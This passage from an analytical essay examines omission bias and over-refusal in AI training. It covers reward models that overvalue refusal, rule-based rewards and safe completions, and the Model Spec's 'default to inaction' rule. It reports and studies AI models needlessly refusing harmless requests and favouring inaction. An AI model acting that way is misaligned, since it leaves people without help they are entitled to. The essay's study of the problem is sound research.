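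The judge might have the opposite problem and fail to correct the raters' omission bias because it also favors refusal and inaction. The AI judges in Pasch's study were more lenient toward ethical refusals than users were, and the models that Cheung and colleagues tested favored inaction more than people did.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a model decides that people didn't mean what they chose. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. This is a good answer for the gambler's fallacy, but for omission bias it assumes that the distinction between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight.

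### Training pairs that differ in one feature

Another approach is to train the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the suspect feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this with the five features that their reward models had exaggerated, such as lists and jargon. For their tests, they had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of a feature, then rewrite the result to take it out again. Rewriting can change other things too, so they compared the two rewritten versions with each other. To correct the reward models, they trained them further on existing preference data plus new pairs in which the version with more of the feature always lost.

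The correction helped, but the reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 32.5% of test pairs, down from 39.4%. The average gap between how often people and reward models favored the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

Making the feature lose every time can also overcorrect, because the reward model can keep improving its fit by widening the gap between the two versions' scores until training ends. People sometimes prefer a list, so a permanent penalty would be wrong. A developer who wants the reward model to ignore a feature could instead include each pair twice, with a different winner each time, so that the best fit is a gap of zero.

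For refusals, writing the pairs is the harder problem. Turning an answer into a refusal also removes the help, so the two versions can't differ in only one respect. But Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added only an apology to an answer, and pairs like theirs could teach a reward model to ignore apologies.

The mirrored transcripts from the clinic example would target omission bias more directly. Suppose the corrected-dose message would injure 10 patients and protect 20. The developer could prefer the agent that lets patients get the message, whether it has to start the job or only leave it running. A reward model that favored inaction couldn't fit both labels. But the labels would teach the model that the difference between acting and not acting is irrelevant in such cases, so someone would have to decide whether that is right.

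### Rule-based rewards

Developers have mostly dealt with over-refusal in a different way, by writing down when a model should refuse and rewarding it for following the rules. In 2024, Mu and colleagues at OpenAI broke their safety policy into simple statements about a response, such as whether it contains an apology, refuses, or criticizes the user. A language model acting as a grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The total reward is

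R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on ratings of helpfulness. The researchers fitted separate weights w for prompts that the model should answer, prompts it should refuse outright, and prompts about self-harm that call for a gentler refusal. They generated four responses to each prompt and used the rules to rank them. They then adjusted the weights until a better response scored at least one point more than a worse one wherever possible, with a loss for each pair of

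max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to an answer to a harmless question and 1.6 to a refusal. The loss is 0.6, and a weight of −0.6 on "refuses" reduces it to zero. On a prohibited request, the weight would have to be positive, so the method adds a refusal constant whose sign depends on the prompt. The rules specify which response should score higher, so there is no need to estimate how biased the raters were.

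The table adds the model trained with rules to the results of the blind evaluation described earlier.

| Safety training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules eliminated most of the over-refusal that came with human ratings, but made the model somewhat less safe. The drop in safety was clearer on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations. By the researchers' own automated measure, 96.0% of responses from the model trained with rules contained no unsafe content, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on human ratings and 69.3% for the one without safety training. On a public set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, the model trained with rules answered 99.5% and the model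 trained on human ratings answered 95.5%.

The rules also helped when the reward model was already too cautious. Adding them to the reward model trained on human safety ratings reduced over-refusals by 16% in a smaller model. But models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests. The largest grader classified 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest classified 44% correctly.

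These results don't show that omission bias caused the original over-refusal, since Mu and colleagues traced the worst of it to missing comparisons. The evaluators also knew the policy well and checked whether each model followed it. If the policy prohibited too much, a model that refused too much would still have scored well.

### Rewarding safe help

A model that follows a rule about which requests to refuse can still only comply or refuse. OpenAI's later method, safe completions, applies the safety rules to the answer instead of the request. As described earlier, it multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score. The older policy had the model refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues explain that graders now judge whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model can describe in broad terms how car thieves work, but not give instructions.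 It should still refuse if a user states an intent to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the type of safety training, and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear, and left safety about the same otherwise. On malicious prompts, the average helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that increase comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, general safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so a model can score higher by making its refusals more useful.

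Reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy provide better evidence. Three to five of them compared the two versions on each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the safe-completion responses as safe, compared with 87% of the responses from the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%, and they also preferred it when asked to balance helpfulness against the risk of enabling harm. These reviewers hadn't written the prompts and had no use for the answers, so people with no stake in a request don't always favor caution. The instruction to balance helpfulness against risk probably helped, as the instructions in *Constitutional AI* may have done.

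GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also did better than the older o3, which was trained to refuse. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to safe completions.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores removes one way for omission bias to affect the reward. A perfectly safe answer gets a safety score of 1, so a refusal can't beat it by being safer. But a grader can still rate answers as less safe than they are. Suppose an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and deserves a safety score of 0.7, for a reward of 0.63. If the grader gives it only 0.5 for safety, the reward falls to 0.45, and a refusal that offers good alternatives can beat it with a reward of 0.5.

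*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a model's internal activity so that the model explains its refusals and offers alternatives, without changing its decision to refuse. This could reduce the harm from needless refusals, but it wouldn't make them rarer.

### Who writes the rules

Written rules let the people who write them, rather than the raters, decide how much caution is right. In the car-theft example, a rater who followed instructions would have rewarded a refusal under the earlier policy and should reward an overview under the later one, whatever the rater's own view.

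People who write rules for a model can have omission bias too, and their company has a further reason to fear harmful answers. One of the goals in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Journalists and courts can usually trace an injury to something a chatbot wrote more easily than to something it declined to write. A company could therefore give more weight to injuries caused by answers than to those caused by refusals, even if its rule writers thought both were equally bad.

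Under the 2025 version, the model should also "default to inaction" when two of its highest-level principles conflict. In the earlier example of the coding agent with a script scheduled for midnight, suppose running the script would violate one such principle and not running it would violate another. Under this rule, the script would run if it was set to start by itself, but not if the agent had to start it. A rater who made the same choices would show omission bias in a test with mirrored frames.

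A default to inaction is easier to defend as a written rule. Most of the highest-level principles are prohibitions, and a model that does nothing will usually break none of them. The rule is also predictable and applies only to rare conflicts. Other guidance in the Model Spec depends more on consequences. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that an agent should favor reversible actions and weigh the risk of side effects against finishing the task well. As an example of avoiding excessive caution, it says that a model asked to help with a business plan for a tobacco company should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification.

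Written rules at least let people see the judgement and argue with it. In the same article, OpenAI says that if a model were told only to "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what it should refuse. Anyone at the company can propose changes to the rules, and a group drawn from several departments approves them. The public can comment, but OpenAI decides. The company also admits that its models don't yet fully follow the rules, so changing them may not change how the models behave.

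OpenAI replaced the 2025 version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is organized around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A needless refusal can conflict with several of these values and a dangerous answer conflicts with harm minimization, so the values alone don't determine how often a model should refuse.

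Examples could help by showing how to weigh the values against one another. But Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. If that is right, they will do little about omission bias in those cases.
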